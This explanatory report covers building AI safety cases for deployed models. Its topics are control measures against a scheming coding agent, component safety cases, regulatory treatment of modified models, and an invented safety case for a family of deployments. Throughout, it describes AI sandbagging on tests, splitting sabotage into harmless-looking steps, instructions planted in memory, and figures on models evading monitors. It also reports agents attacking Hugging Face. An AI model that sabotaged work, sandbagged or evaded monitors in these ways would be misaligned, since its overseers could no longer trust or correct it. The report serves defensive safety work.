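### Why RobotCorp couldn't use it

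DeepMind made its claim about internal deployment, where Google's own staff would oversee the model. Barrett and colleagues write, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". They conclude that DeepMind's "inability" case is really a *control* case, meaning an argument that measures around the model would prevent harm. RobotCorp would have to supply those measures itself, and it can't copy Google's because DeepMind didn't describe them in any detail. DeepMind also didn't specify whether "internal" meant its own teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

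The two companies also need protection from different amounts of harm. DeepMind left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers assumed it meant a loss above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. RobotCorp's limit is a loss of $10 million, with no deaths and at most one casualty. A proof that the agent can't cause a billion-dollar loss wouldn't show that it can't make a robot arm kill one worker. Knight Capital's loss would have been 46 times RobotCorp's limit, but less than half of what the reviewers counted as severe.

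The test results are also hard to apply to a customer's deployment, because DeepMind mostly tested the model without the memory, tools and permissions of a working agent. A coding agent may not need much situational awareness if its user has given it the company's code and security documents. It may not need much stealth either, if it can divide an attack into steps that each look harmless.

RobotCorp's team kept DeepMind's argument in an early version of their safety case as a minor source of confidence. They plan to remove it, partly because it makes little sense to rely on an argument they describe elsewhere as flawed.

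### Rebuilding the argument around controls

The team set its own target, which was a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months. They divided this allowance between malicious people, mistakes by the agent and scheming:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

They then dropped DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on an AI as on a person. They replaced it with a claim that RobotCorp could test: its checks will prevent or detect at least a proportion E of the harmful changes that a specified adversary makes to the code. This adversary programs at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread an attack over any number of changes, but it can't alter the systems that check its work.

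| Control | How it works | Weakness the team recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Software blocks any change that doesn't match an approved requirement or change ticket | The requirement may be wrong |
| Automated checks | Several different tools examine the code on systems the agent can't alter | The tools may all miss the same faults |
| Combined analysis | Software examines all the agent's changes together, looking for an attack in pieces | No standard precedent exists for this control |
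| Independent review | Two people check safety-relevant changes before reading the agent's explanation | A well-disguised fault may get past both |
| Take-down | If staff confirm scheming, they suspend the agent and remove its code from every build | The code may already be in a product |

If harmful code gets through anyway, physical limits on the robot should still prevent an injury, and the agent can't change them. Suppose the agent tries once to insert dangerous code, and the physical limits fail with probability f. If the two kinds of protection fail independently, RobotCorp needs

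(1 − E) × f ≤ 1/40,000

If E is 99% (an invented figure), f can be at most 1 in 400. If the agent makes ten attempts, f has to be about ten times smaller. This argument is much better than the analogy with employees because RobotCorp can measure both quantities.

But it is still only a plan. The team set no value for E, and all the evidence for the five controls is "to be gathered". One planned test spreads attacks over two to five changes, although the adversary may use any number. The team also assigned the whole 1 in 40,000 allowance for scheming to sabotaged product code, which leaves nothing for direct attacks by the agent on RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finance software.

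The team therefore narrowed the decision from whether RobotCorp could use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company to whether the product development team could use a coding agent, and then to whether RobotCorp should pay for building the controls and collecting the evidence. This was sensible because the company can stop funding the project at any time but can't undo an injury. It also means that 12 weeks of work produced no argument for using the agent, although a real company would have more people and could run the tests.

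### What a component safety case would contain

Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply a *component safety case*, which covers one part of a larger system and states the conditions under which the system's builder can use it. Suppliers to carmakers and railways already provide such documents. According to Barrett and colleagues, frontier AI developers don't, so each customer has to work out the model's dangers alone.

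They ask for conditions of use, an analysis of failures and vulnerabilities, and test results that customers can use to define their adversary. The earlier review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, has a longer list of what developers should give reviewers, and much of it would also be useful to customers. The table combines the two lists, with invented examples for a coding agent.

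| Part of the document | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|
| The exact system the claims cover | Model version, agent software, tools and monitors |
| Conditions the customer must meet | The agent can't alter the systems that check its code |
| Known failures and routes of attack, with rates | How often the agent deletes files without permission |
| Capability results | How often the agent hid a planted fault from expert reviewers |
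| Test methods | Prompts, pass marks and attempts to draw out the model's full ability |
| Unresolved doubts | The model may have recognised some of the tests |
| Limits on validity | An expiry date, and the changes that require new tests |

With this document, RobotCorp could use evidence, rather than a guess, to set its adversary's skill level. It would still have to build and test its own controls.

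A stronger component case would spare customers much of that work. If a developer could show that a model is incapable of causing harm, regardless of oversight, every customer could reuse the result. Barrett and colleagues doubt that this is still possible for the most capable systems, and cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A developer could instead argue that its model is aligned and so wouldn't cause harm in any setting, but Barrett and colleagues know of no component case that does this.

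### Evidence from the rest of a model's life

The developer could also include evidence from before it tested the finished model. Feakins and colleagues, who think AI safety cases have drawn too little on established safety engineering, show how in a case study. Their top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under it they place two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide its real goals. For each danger, they make separate arguments about the controls during development, during deployment and after deployment.

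In the weapons example, a model can help because its training data includes relevant material, and the data is too large for the developer to remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model with human feedback. Some harmful answers will still get through, so the developer adds *deliberative alignment*, further training meant to catch them. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

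DeepMind's second claim depends almost entirely on tests of the model's behaviour, so if Gemini deliberately did badly on them, little else would support the claim. In Feakins and colleagues' structure, a developer misled by a test would still have its evidence about training data and later monitoring.

Some of that evidence would also be more useful to customers than DeepMind's assumption about oversight. Customers who deploy the model don't get oversight from Google's managers, but they do get the effects of filtering its training data, at least until somebody fine-tunes it. Evidence about monitoring after release helps only customers whose use the developer monitors.

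However, the case study is an illustration, and its evidence comes from published research on various models. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, but a developer couldn't use that result for a different model without repeating the experiment. The top goal also doesn't specify a deployment, and its "catastrophic" threshold is far above RobotCorp's limit. Feakins and colleagues raise this problem themselves, asking whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars. For a component case, the answer should be no, because customers need to know about smaller failures too.

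### Why developers might refuse

A list of a model's failures would be useful to attackers and competitors. The reviewers of DeepMind's case accept that developers may need to withhold details of their infrastructure, monitors, security settings and private tests. They want developers to state that the withheld evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. A firm the size of RobotCorp probably wouldn't qualify as a trusted reviewer, so it would have to rely on another reviewer's verdict. This is a reasonable compromise because one review could serve thousands of customers. The review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, which is a lot of work for one robotics firm but trivial for Google.

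Liability is harder to settle, because if a developer states in writing what customers can rely on, an injured worker's lawyer can quote it. The developer might respond by writing conditions so strict that hardly anyone could meet them, which would protect the developer but leave RobotCorp without a claim it could use. Clear conditions can also protect a developer fairly. If RobotCorp let the agent edit its own tests after the developer had warned against it, the developer would have a good defence. A customer should check whether it can meet the conditions before it buys, and treat impossible conditions as a refusal to make any claim.

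Component cases are still worth writing when models are updated often, but they should have a version number and an expiry date. RobotCorp's team tied their argument to one combination of model version, agent software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but can't add it to the product until the agent passes the tests again. This works only if the developer announces each update, and it could be tiresome if updates come every few weeks. Claims about what a model can't do will also expire quickly, because developers are trying to improve situational awareness and planning, which make models more useful. DeepMind limited its argument to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors, within four months.

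A component case only has to cover uses that meet its conditions, so the developer doesn't need to foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The greater danger is that nobody thinks to include a necessary condition. RobotCorp's team found several gaps when they compared their safety case with British government guidance on employees who harm their own organisations. They had not considered that the agent might manipulate staff, teach a malicious employee new skills or help an outsider get into the company's systems. They also suspected that long-term use of the agent would change employees' behaviour in ways the team couldn't predict, and thought that more evidence wouldn't resolve this doubt. A developer with thousands of customers will hear about such problems long before most of those customers encounter them, so it is the obvious party to collect the reports and add new conditions.

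## What do regulators accept for modified or related AI models?

EU law entitles companies such as RobotCorp to some documentation about a general-purpose model they build on, though much less than a component safety case would contain. It also has rules for developers that change a model or release a second version. Neither the EU nor California requires a regulator to approve a frontier model before release, so a developer carries over its own earlier assessment rather than a regulator's approval. By contrast, the US regulator for medical devices authorises the product and can authorise some future changes along with it.

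### How the EU counts models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

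The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model whatever its developer does to it after its first large training run. GPT-6 Cyber therefore probably counts as the same model as Astra, even though OpenAI trained it further. Developers also can't cite safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class. The Guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

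The Code also defines a model broadly enough to include versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. The developer has to assess the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. Anthropic would therefore have to assess both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The developer reports its assessment to the EU's AI Office in a *Model Report*. The report must describe the versions on the market, how their safeguards and risks differ, and how their test scores compare. This would clear up much of the confusion in system cards about which version a test covers, although the public may see only a summary.

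A developer doesn't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. But it must state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for acceptable risk would no longer hold, much as a contract lists its assumptions. It must also complete a full reassessment before releasing a change that materially undermines the argument. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, additional tools and more computing power when the model runs. Removing a safeguard would also count if the argument depended on that safeguard, though the Code doesn't list this as an example.

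### Models "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed

The Code reduces a developer's duties for a model that closely resembles a *safe reference model*. The reference model must either have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, with its Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. In both cases, the developer must know the reference model well, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

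For each systemic risk, the new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the harm could happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in design, capabilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards is likely to raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

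The developer has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty in the second and third conditions. If it meets all three, it is free of several duties:

- It doesn't have to arrange independent outside tests of the model for that risk.
- It doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release, which would otherwise include the version with the fewest safeguards.
- It doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months, provided the model passes for every risk the developer has identified.
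- It doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report.

The developer must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its Model Report.

The FAR.AI talk *The EU Code of Practice* applies the clause to a developer that trains three models of different sizes, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The developer demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. This is a worst-case configuration argument, in which the strongest model represents the rest. METR's (2025) sample safety framework, which any developer can copy, includes a section on such models.

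Developers compare single versions under the Code, so they could probably apply the same test to two deployments of one model. Suppose Anthropic had fully assessed Mythos 5 and wanted to treat Fable 5 as similarly safe. The argument would be easy for cyberattacks, because Fable has the same weights as Mythos, with classifiers added. It would be harder for loss of control, because Fable's public release adds routes to harm, which could make it fail the first condition. Fable might then need outside tests for loss of control but not for cyberattacks. It would also lose the exemption from six-monthly updates, because that exemption requires passing the test for every risk.

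In the other direction, Fable would be a poor reference for Mythos, because the missing classifiers are a known difference. The Code lists restricting access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard, so Anthropic could argue that vetting makes up for the missing classifiers, but it would need separate evidence about the vetting.

Assessing each risk separately avoids a common mistake in worst-case arguments, but the second and third conditions are weaker than they look. The second relies on lightweight benchmarks, which mostly measure what a model can do, and capability was a poor guide to how readily Mythos 5 continued sabotage. The third covers only known differences in behaviour, and a developer that runs few tests will find few of them. A model can also qualify as a reference because of its release date, without ever having been fully assessed under the Code.

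If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. That is a long time if the reference model lost its status because of a flaw that the new model shares. The developer's other duties continue, though, so it would have to act sooner if it no longer judged the new model's risks acceptable.

### When a customer becomes the provider

The Commission treats a customer who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A customer who can't find out or estimate the original figure can instead use a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for a systemic-risk model.

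Above this level, the European Commission thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how the risk will change. The customer therefore takes on the duties of a systemic-risk provider and has to notify the Commission. Few modifications are currently that large, and the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning won't make a customer a provider.

However, computing power is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. The Guidelines note that training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning the whole model doesn't change its size, so a customer's compute can be compared with the original by the amount of data alone. For example, a model might be trained on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and then fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. The figure of 6,000 comes from Betley and colleagues,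 who used that many examples of insecure code to make models broadly misaligned. The other figures are invented.

threshold: 15 trillion ÷ 3 = 5 trillion tokens

fine-tuning: 6,000 × 500 = 3 million tokens

The fine-tuning would have to be more than a million times larger to make the customer a provider. A high threshold still makes sense for small companies, which could hardly carry out a full assessment of a frontier model. But it leaves the original developer as the only party with duties for the model, including a duty under the Code to make its safeguards robust against fine-tuning attacks. A developer that has published its weights can't see what customers have done with them.

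The answer may be different when customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers. The Guidelines suggest that whoever controls the weights may count as the modifier. If the developer counts as the modifier, each customer's version is part of the developer's own model and the developer's duties cover it.

### High-risk systems and changes planned in advance

The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk systems*, such as software that ranks job applicants. These rules apply to a complete system with an intended purpose. Before its provider can sell it, the system must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For many kinds of system, the provider does the assessment itself.

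The provider needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

For example, the maker of a recruitment system could plan to retrain it every month on new applications, within stated limits on its error rates for men and women. Retraining within those limits wouldn't need a new assessment, but selling the system as a tool for deciding whom to dismiss would, because that is a new purpose. An employer that repurposes a general chatbot to rank applicants can become a provider without changing any weights.

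The harder case is a recruitment system built on a model that another company serves over a network. If that company replaces the model, the recruitment system changes without its maker having planned it, and the maker may not know whether the system still complies. Here too, the maker could ask for a fixed version or limits on updates. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses substantial modification when several companies contribute to a system, and one of its cases is a recruitment and staff-evaluation system.

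These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley says the amendment has been in force since 27 July. According to the leasing-industry body Leaseurope, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Nobody therefore has practical experience of how strictly regulators will judge a planned change.

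### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further than the EU in letting companies get future changes authorised in advance. A manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should contain the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes can still require one.

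Suppose a company sells software that finds suspicious spots on lung scans, and it wants to support two more makes of scanner. Its plan could look like this:

| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Modification | Retrain the software on scans from two named scanners |
| Method | Test it on 1,000 new scans; release it only if it finds at least 94% of the spots and does no worse than before on the old scanners |
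| Impact assessment | The new version might raise more false alarms, so the test also limits those |

If the retrained software finds only 92% of the spots, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to diagnose heart disease as well, the company needs to make a new submission to the FDA.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and its manufacturer used a change control plan to allow for later modifications. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices.

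A change control plan resembles the aviation practice of verifying a whole range of settings, but the FDA accepts a test for future versions instead of evidence about every value in the range. An AI developer could write a similar plan for a classifier that screens requests. The plan would name the kinds of retraining allowed, set a maximum miss rate on a fresh set of harmful requests, and require skilled testers to attack the classifier for a fixed number of hours. A plan for new weights in a frontier model would be much harder to write because, unlike the lung software, the model doesn't have a single job with a measurable error rate.

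### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. They can put all this in a system card, which most of them already produce.

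The law largely lets developers decide what counts as a substantial modification, but a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides. This is flexible, and outsiders can at least hold the company to its own rule. However, one developer could treat removing a cyber classifier as a substantial modification while another treats it as a new setting on the same model.

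The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, also explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model's answers if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. A rule about modified versions could easily miss these models, because distillation produces a new set of weights. The state later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law, so the final rule may treat distillation differently.

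### Model, system or range of changes?

The rules differ in what an assessment or authorisation covers, and this affects how well they deal with a change of safeguards or tools.

| Rules | What the decision covers | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A model, including its important versions | How much testing each combination of safeguards and tools needs |
| EU high-risk rules | A system with an intended purpose, plus planned changes | Dangerous systems whose purpose isn't on the high-risk list |
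| FDA change control plans | A device and a described range of changes | Any AI product that isn't a medical device |
| California's SB 53 | A model or a substantially modified version | Whether different safeguards or tools make a version "substantially modified" |

The requirements differ, for example, when a developer removes the classifiers from a version of a frontier model for a vetted security firm. This version isn't a medical device and its purpose probably isn't on the EU's high-risk list, so the two sets of rules that deal best with planned changes probably don't apply. The Code does apply, and it would require the developer to describe the version and assess the risk of removing the classifiers. In California, the developer might decide that the version needs no new report.

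Tools that a customer adds are easier to miss. If the security firm connects the model to its clients' networks, it uses no training compute, so it would never become the model's provider under the Commission's test. The original developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that such connections materially undermine its safety argument. But the developer can only do this if it knows about the connections, and a customer has little reason to report them.

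## What would a safety case for a family of AI deployments look like?

Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor California's law specifies how to make the safety argument for each combination of safeguards and tools. The following example shows how a developer might do this. The developer, its products and all its numbers are invented.

The developer runs one model on its own servers and sells it in three access tiers. In the public tier, a classifier blocks dangerous requests about hacking and biology. For vetted security firms it blocks only the biology requests, and for vetted biologists only the hacking requests. Customers in every tier can choose no tools, a sandbox for running code, or the same sandbox with live internet access. Only public-tier customers can fine-tune the model, and they cannot combine fine-tuning with live internet access.

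Without the two restrictions on fine-tuning, there would be 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations. Banning fine-tuning in the vetted tiers removes six, and banning it in combination with live internet removes one more, which leaves 11.

| Access | No tools | Sandboxed code | Live internet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, original model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Public, fine-tuned model | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
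| Vetted cyber | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Vetted biology | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The two fine-tuned configurations represent every model customers might make. The developer can't test those models in advance, so it has to argue instead for a procedure in which no fine-tuned copy is deployed until it passes a fixed set of tests.

### The top claim and six modules

The top claim is that in each permitted configuration, the chance that the deployment contributes to serious harm over the next three months is at most T. The developer defines serious harm as a death or a loss above $50 million, whether it comes from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an action by the model that nobody requested.

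This limit applies to each configuration separately, so the chance that at least one of the 11 contributes to serious harm could be as high as 11T, or about 1 in 900 if T is 1 in 10,000. A developer that cares about the total risk therefore also needs a limit for the whole family, and every configuration it adds uses up part of it.

Six modules support the top claim.

| Module | Configurations | Assumption | Guarantee | Evidence needed |
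|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | All 11 | The weights are the tested version, or a fine-tuned copy that passed its tests | The model attempts a seriously harmful action that nobody requested in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks | Alignment tests at each tool level; tests of every fine-tuned copy |
| Misuse classifier | All 11, with a different classifier in each tier | Every request and answer passes through the tier's classifier | A skilled attacker needs at least 100 hours to get serious help on a blocked subject | Attacks on each classifier by skilled testers |
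| User vetting | 6 (cyber and biology) | At most 50 malicious people apply each year | At most 1 in 50 malicious applicants gets access | Fake applications by hired testers; audits of accepted customers |
| Tool containment | 7 (all those with tools) | The network in use matches the one the engineers tested | Code reaches the internet only in configurations that permit it, and only through a gateway that staff can close | Attempts to break out of the running system |
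| Monitoring | All 11 | Every conversation reaches the log | Staff suspend an account within 30 minutes of a serious alert | Drills with planted attacks |
| Interactions | All 11 | The engineers' list of interactions is complete | Each module's assumptions still hold when all the modules operate together | Tests of complete deployments; records of past incidents |

In the public and biology tiers, the classifier is the main defence against hackers. The cyber tier has no classifier for hacking, so the developer relies mainly on vetting there. Either module can support the claim that attackers rarely get serious help with hacking, and a contract records which one does so in each tier.

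A figure of 100 hours doesn't translate directly into a probability of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use such a figure to estimate risk for one hypothetical AI assistant. The developer has testers attack the safeguards to estimate how much effort it takes to evade them, then puts that estimate into a mathematical model of how far the extra effort discourages misuse. This gives the developer a continuous measure of risk during deployment. In the invented family, each of the three classifiers would need its own estimate of effort, but the developer could use the same mathematical model for all three.

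### A new public classifier

Suppose the developer replaces the public classifier with one that blocks fewer harmless questions. All five public configurations use the public classifier, so the developer has to recheck them. The six vetted configurations use other classifiers, so they keep the "reuse" mark.

The developer can share much of the testing among the five, but testing only the plain chatbot isn't enough. A model with a sandbox could write a harmful program to a file without showing it in an answer. A customer could also fine-tune the model to answer in a private code that the classifier can't read. The testers should attack the classifier at each tool level and on a few fine-tuned copies. The old classifier can keep running during these tests.

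The change affects only five configurations because each tier has its own classifier. The developer could have built the public classifier by combining the biology tier's hacking classifier with the cyber tier's biology classifier. A new hacking classifier would then affect eight configurations, five public and three biology. Sharing components saves work at the start, but later changes to them affect more of the family.

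### A memory for security firms

Next, the developer offers security firms an optional memory that lets the model keep notes between sessions. This doubles the cyber tier from three configurations to six and brings the family to 14. The safety case doesn't yet support the three configurations with memory, and the developer shouldn't sell them until it does.

The developer can reuse some of its existing evidence. The customers are the same firms, so the evidence about how it vets them still applies. Its tests of the biology classifier also apply, provided that the classifier reads the notes as well as the conversation.

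But memory creates dangers that the existing tests didn't cover. A malicious website could plant an instruction in the notes, and the model might follow it a week later. An attack spread over several sessions could look harmless to a monitor that reads one session at a time. If the engineers relied on wiping the sandbox after every session, anything saved in the notes now bypasses that protection.

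The old 11 configurations keep their support only if switching memory off disables it completely. The developer should check that the model can't read or write notes for a customer who hasn't chosen memory. The developer could also begin by allowing memory only without tools. That would add one configuration instead of three and let the developer learn how customers use memory before combining it with live internet access.

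### New weights

When the developer replaces the model, every claim about the model's behaviour has to be rechecked in all 14 configurations. Customers' fine-tuned copies were made from the old weights, so each customer has to fine-tune the new model, and each new copy has to pass the tests.

The change also affects evidence outside the behaviour module. The engineers tested containment by having the old model try to break out, and the new model may be better at breaking out. They need to repeat those tests in the nine configurations that now have tools. They should also repeat the monitoring drills, because the new model's harmful actions may look different in the log.

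Evidence about the vetting procedure may still be valid, since nobody has changed how staff check applications. If the procedure admitted 1 in 50 malicious applicants last month, it probably does so today. But that rate may now be too high, because an attacker whose model can carry out a whole attack is more dangerous than one whose model finds software flaws. The developer may be able to keep the vetting evidence but still have to recalculate whether the six cyber and three biology configurations meet T.

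Anthropic did a similar review of the alignment claims in its August risk report when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, to decide which needed updating. It found no reason to change four of the eight main claims. It judged the evidence for two others somewhat weaker, because staff had used Mythos 5.1 less than they had used Mythos 5 by the time of that report. It kept both claims because other evidence supported them.

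The hardest case was Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In LinuxArena, a test of covert action, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as the older Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also upgraded the model that monitors its systems, so it compared how well each model evaded the monitor of its time. Mythos Preview had evaded its monitor in 15% of attempts, with or without written reasoning. Mythos 5.1 evaded the newer monitor in 22% of attempts without written reasoning and 13.9% with it. Anthropic concluded that the claim wasn't significantly weaker. That conclusion is generous given the 22% result, but Anthropic was right to test each model against its own monitor, because the risk depends on whether a model can evade the monitor it is used with.

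### The interaction module

The interaction module is the weakest part of the case because it relies on the engineers' list of interactions being complete, and that assumption is the hardest to check. The other five modules form only ten pairs, so a team can discuss them all in an afternoon. But the team can still miss an interaction within a pair, or one that arises only when three modules are combined.

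The new public classifier could cause such an interaction. Suppose it stops attackers so well that many of them apply to the cyber tier instead, and the number of malicious applicants rises from 50 a year to 200. The vetting staff still admit only 1 in 50 of them, but four attackers now get in each year instead of one. The change analysis did not re-examine the cyber tier because the analysis follows recorded links between parts of the system, and nobody had recorded a link from the public classifier to the people who apply for vetted access. The developer would notice only if somebody was monitoring the applications.

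A single setting can also disable several modules. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one such case. A flag meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking of biological requests and the logging of suspicious ones on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access while the flag was on, between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

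In the invented family, the same failure would break the assumptions of the classifier and monitoring modules at once, while weak vetting removed a third defence. A developer that had multiplied the three failure rates would have badly underestimated the chance of all three defences failing together. The feedback platform would also be a twelfth configuration, missing from the feature model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the flag was still active, was meant to cover all the company's models, including those it ran only internally, but Anthropic later admitted that the report hadn't covered the feedback platforms.

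Anthropic searched the contractors' messages afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse. It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it has changed its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks similar problems are more likely to exist elsewhere.

Engineers could look for such interactions by listing everything that can switch off each module, such as flags, administrator accounts and software failures. Anything that can switch off two modules needs its own argument. Engineers should also compare the feature model with the systems actually running, since a list of products for sale won't include a contractor platform. Neither search proves that the list of interactions is complete, so the developer should search again after each incident.

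### One error in every branch

The 11 configurations share a good deal of evidence, including the tests of the original weights, the monitoring drills and the mathematical model that estimates risk from an attacker's effort. They may also share a program that grades the test answers. If that program counts some harmful answers as harmless, the test results will look safer than they should in every branch of the argument.

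Suppose the evidence for each configuration has a 1% chance of being wrong. With independent evidence for each of the 11, the chance that at least one argument fails is

1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 10%

but all 11 would almost never fail together. If they all rely on one shared piece of evidence, the chance of any failure is only 1%, but then the whole family fails at once. The average number of failed arguments is the same in both cases:

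11 × 0.01 = 0.11

Sharing evidence makes errors affect several deployments at once, though it doesn't make errors more common. This is worse for a developer that could cope with withdrawing one product but not all of them, and for customers who would otherwise have switched to another tier.

The developer can check shared evidence more thoroughly than other evidence. A second team could test the weights with different questions, and people could grade a sample of the answers by hand. The second check has to differ enough from the first to catch errors the first one missed.

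### Compared with eleven separate cases

If the developer wrote a separate safety case for each of the original 11 configurations, it would need 57 module-sized arguments: 11 each for model behaviour, classifiers, monitoring and interactions, 6 for vetting and 7 for containment. In the family case, apart from interactions, it needs ten:

| Module | Arguments in the family case |
|---|---|
| Model behaviour | 2: original weights and fine-tuned copies |
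| Misuse classifier | 3: one for each tier |
| User vetting | 2: cyber and biology |
| Tool containment | 2: with and without live internet |
| Monitoring | 1 |

The engineers still have to consider interactions in all 11 configurations, so the saving there is much smaller. These figures also count arguments rather than hours, and the family case needs extra work on labels, contracts and the feature model. A wrong label can leave several configurations without support.

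Separate cases would be easier to read. A biologist's employer that wants to know about one deployment doesn't need the rules for fine-tuning. But software could also produce a shorter case for that deployment by selecting the relevant branches. Separate cases probably wouldn't avoid the problem of shared evidence, because the developer would probably copy the same test results into all 11. Any error in those results would then affect every case, and it would be harder to see which ones relied on them.

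How much work a family case saves depends more on the type of change than on the number of configurations. When the developer introduces a new public classifier, it revises one branch instead of finding and editing five documents, but new weights require it to recheck most of the argument with or without a family case. A company that replaces its model every month and rarely changes anything else would therefore gain much less from a family case than one that keeps the same weights and often adjusts its safeguards.

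### The closest published examples

No developer appears to have published a safety case that covers every permitted combination of access, fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic has come closest with its risk reports, in which it bases its arguments on one or two models and extends the conclusions to others.

Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its developer or another powerful organisation. It structured the argument so that it could also cover later models with similar capabilities and risks. Claude Opus 4.1 met these conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

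The pilot report also pairs its assumptions with events that would cast doubt on them, and the invented case would benefit from doing the same. For example, the report's argument assumes that many forms of monitoring give staff a view of the model's behaviour. A new deployment in a relevant setting would cast doubt on this if fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of it. A specific date or number is much easier to act on than a general promise to keep assumptions under review.

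Anthropic expected nearly every new model to need some fresh assessment of alignment. It exempted only "patch" runs that used less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and that it didn't expect to affect alignment. A customer's fine-tuning in the invented family would easily meet the 5% limit, but unless the developer tested the copy, it would have no good reason to expect the behaviour to be unchanged.

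The February 2026 report has a wider scope. For most risks, Anthropic focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and covers others more briefly. For known chemical and biological weapons, it discusses both Opus 4.6, the most capable model under its stronger protections, and Sonnet 4, the most capable under its weaker protections. This is a sensible use of a worst-case argument, because a weaker model with fewer safeguards can be more dangerous. The report also has sections on a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and on Claude Gov.

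*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) goes further and recommends building a full case as "a network of reusable modules", in which only the specific claims and evidence change from one system to the next. In the invented family, this would work well for vetting, where the cyber and biology tiers could follow the same outline with different evidence. It would work less well for interactions, because a new module can change the risks that existing modules have to address.
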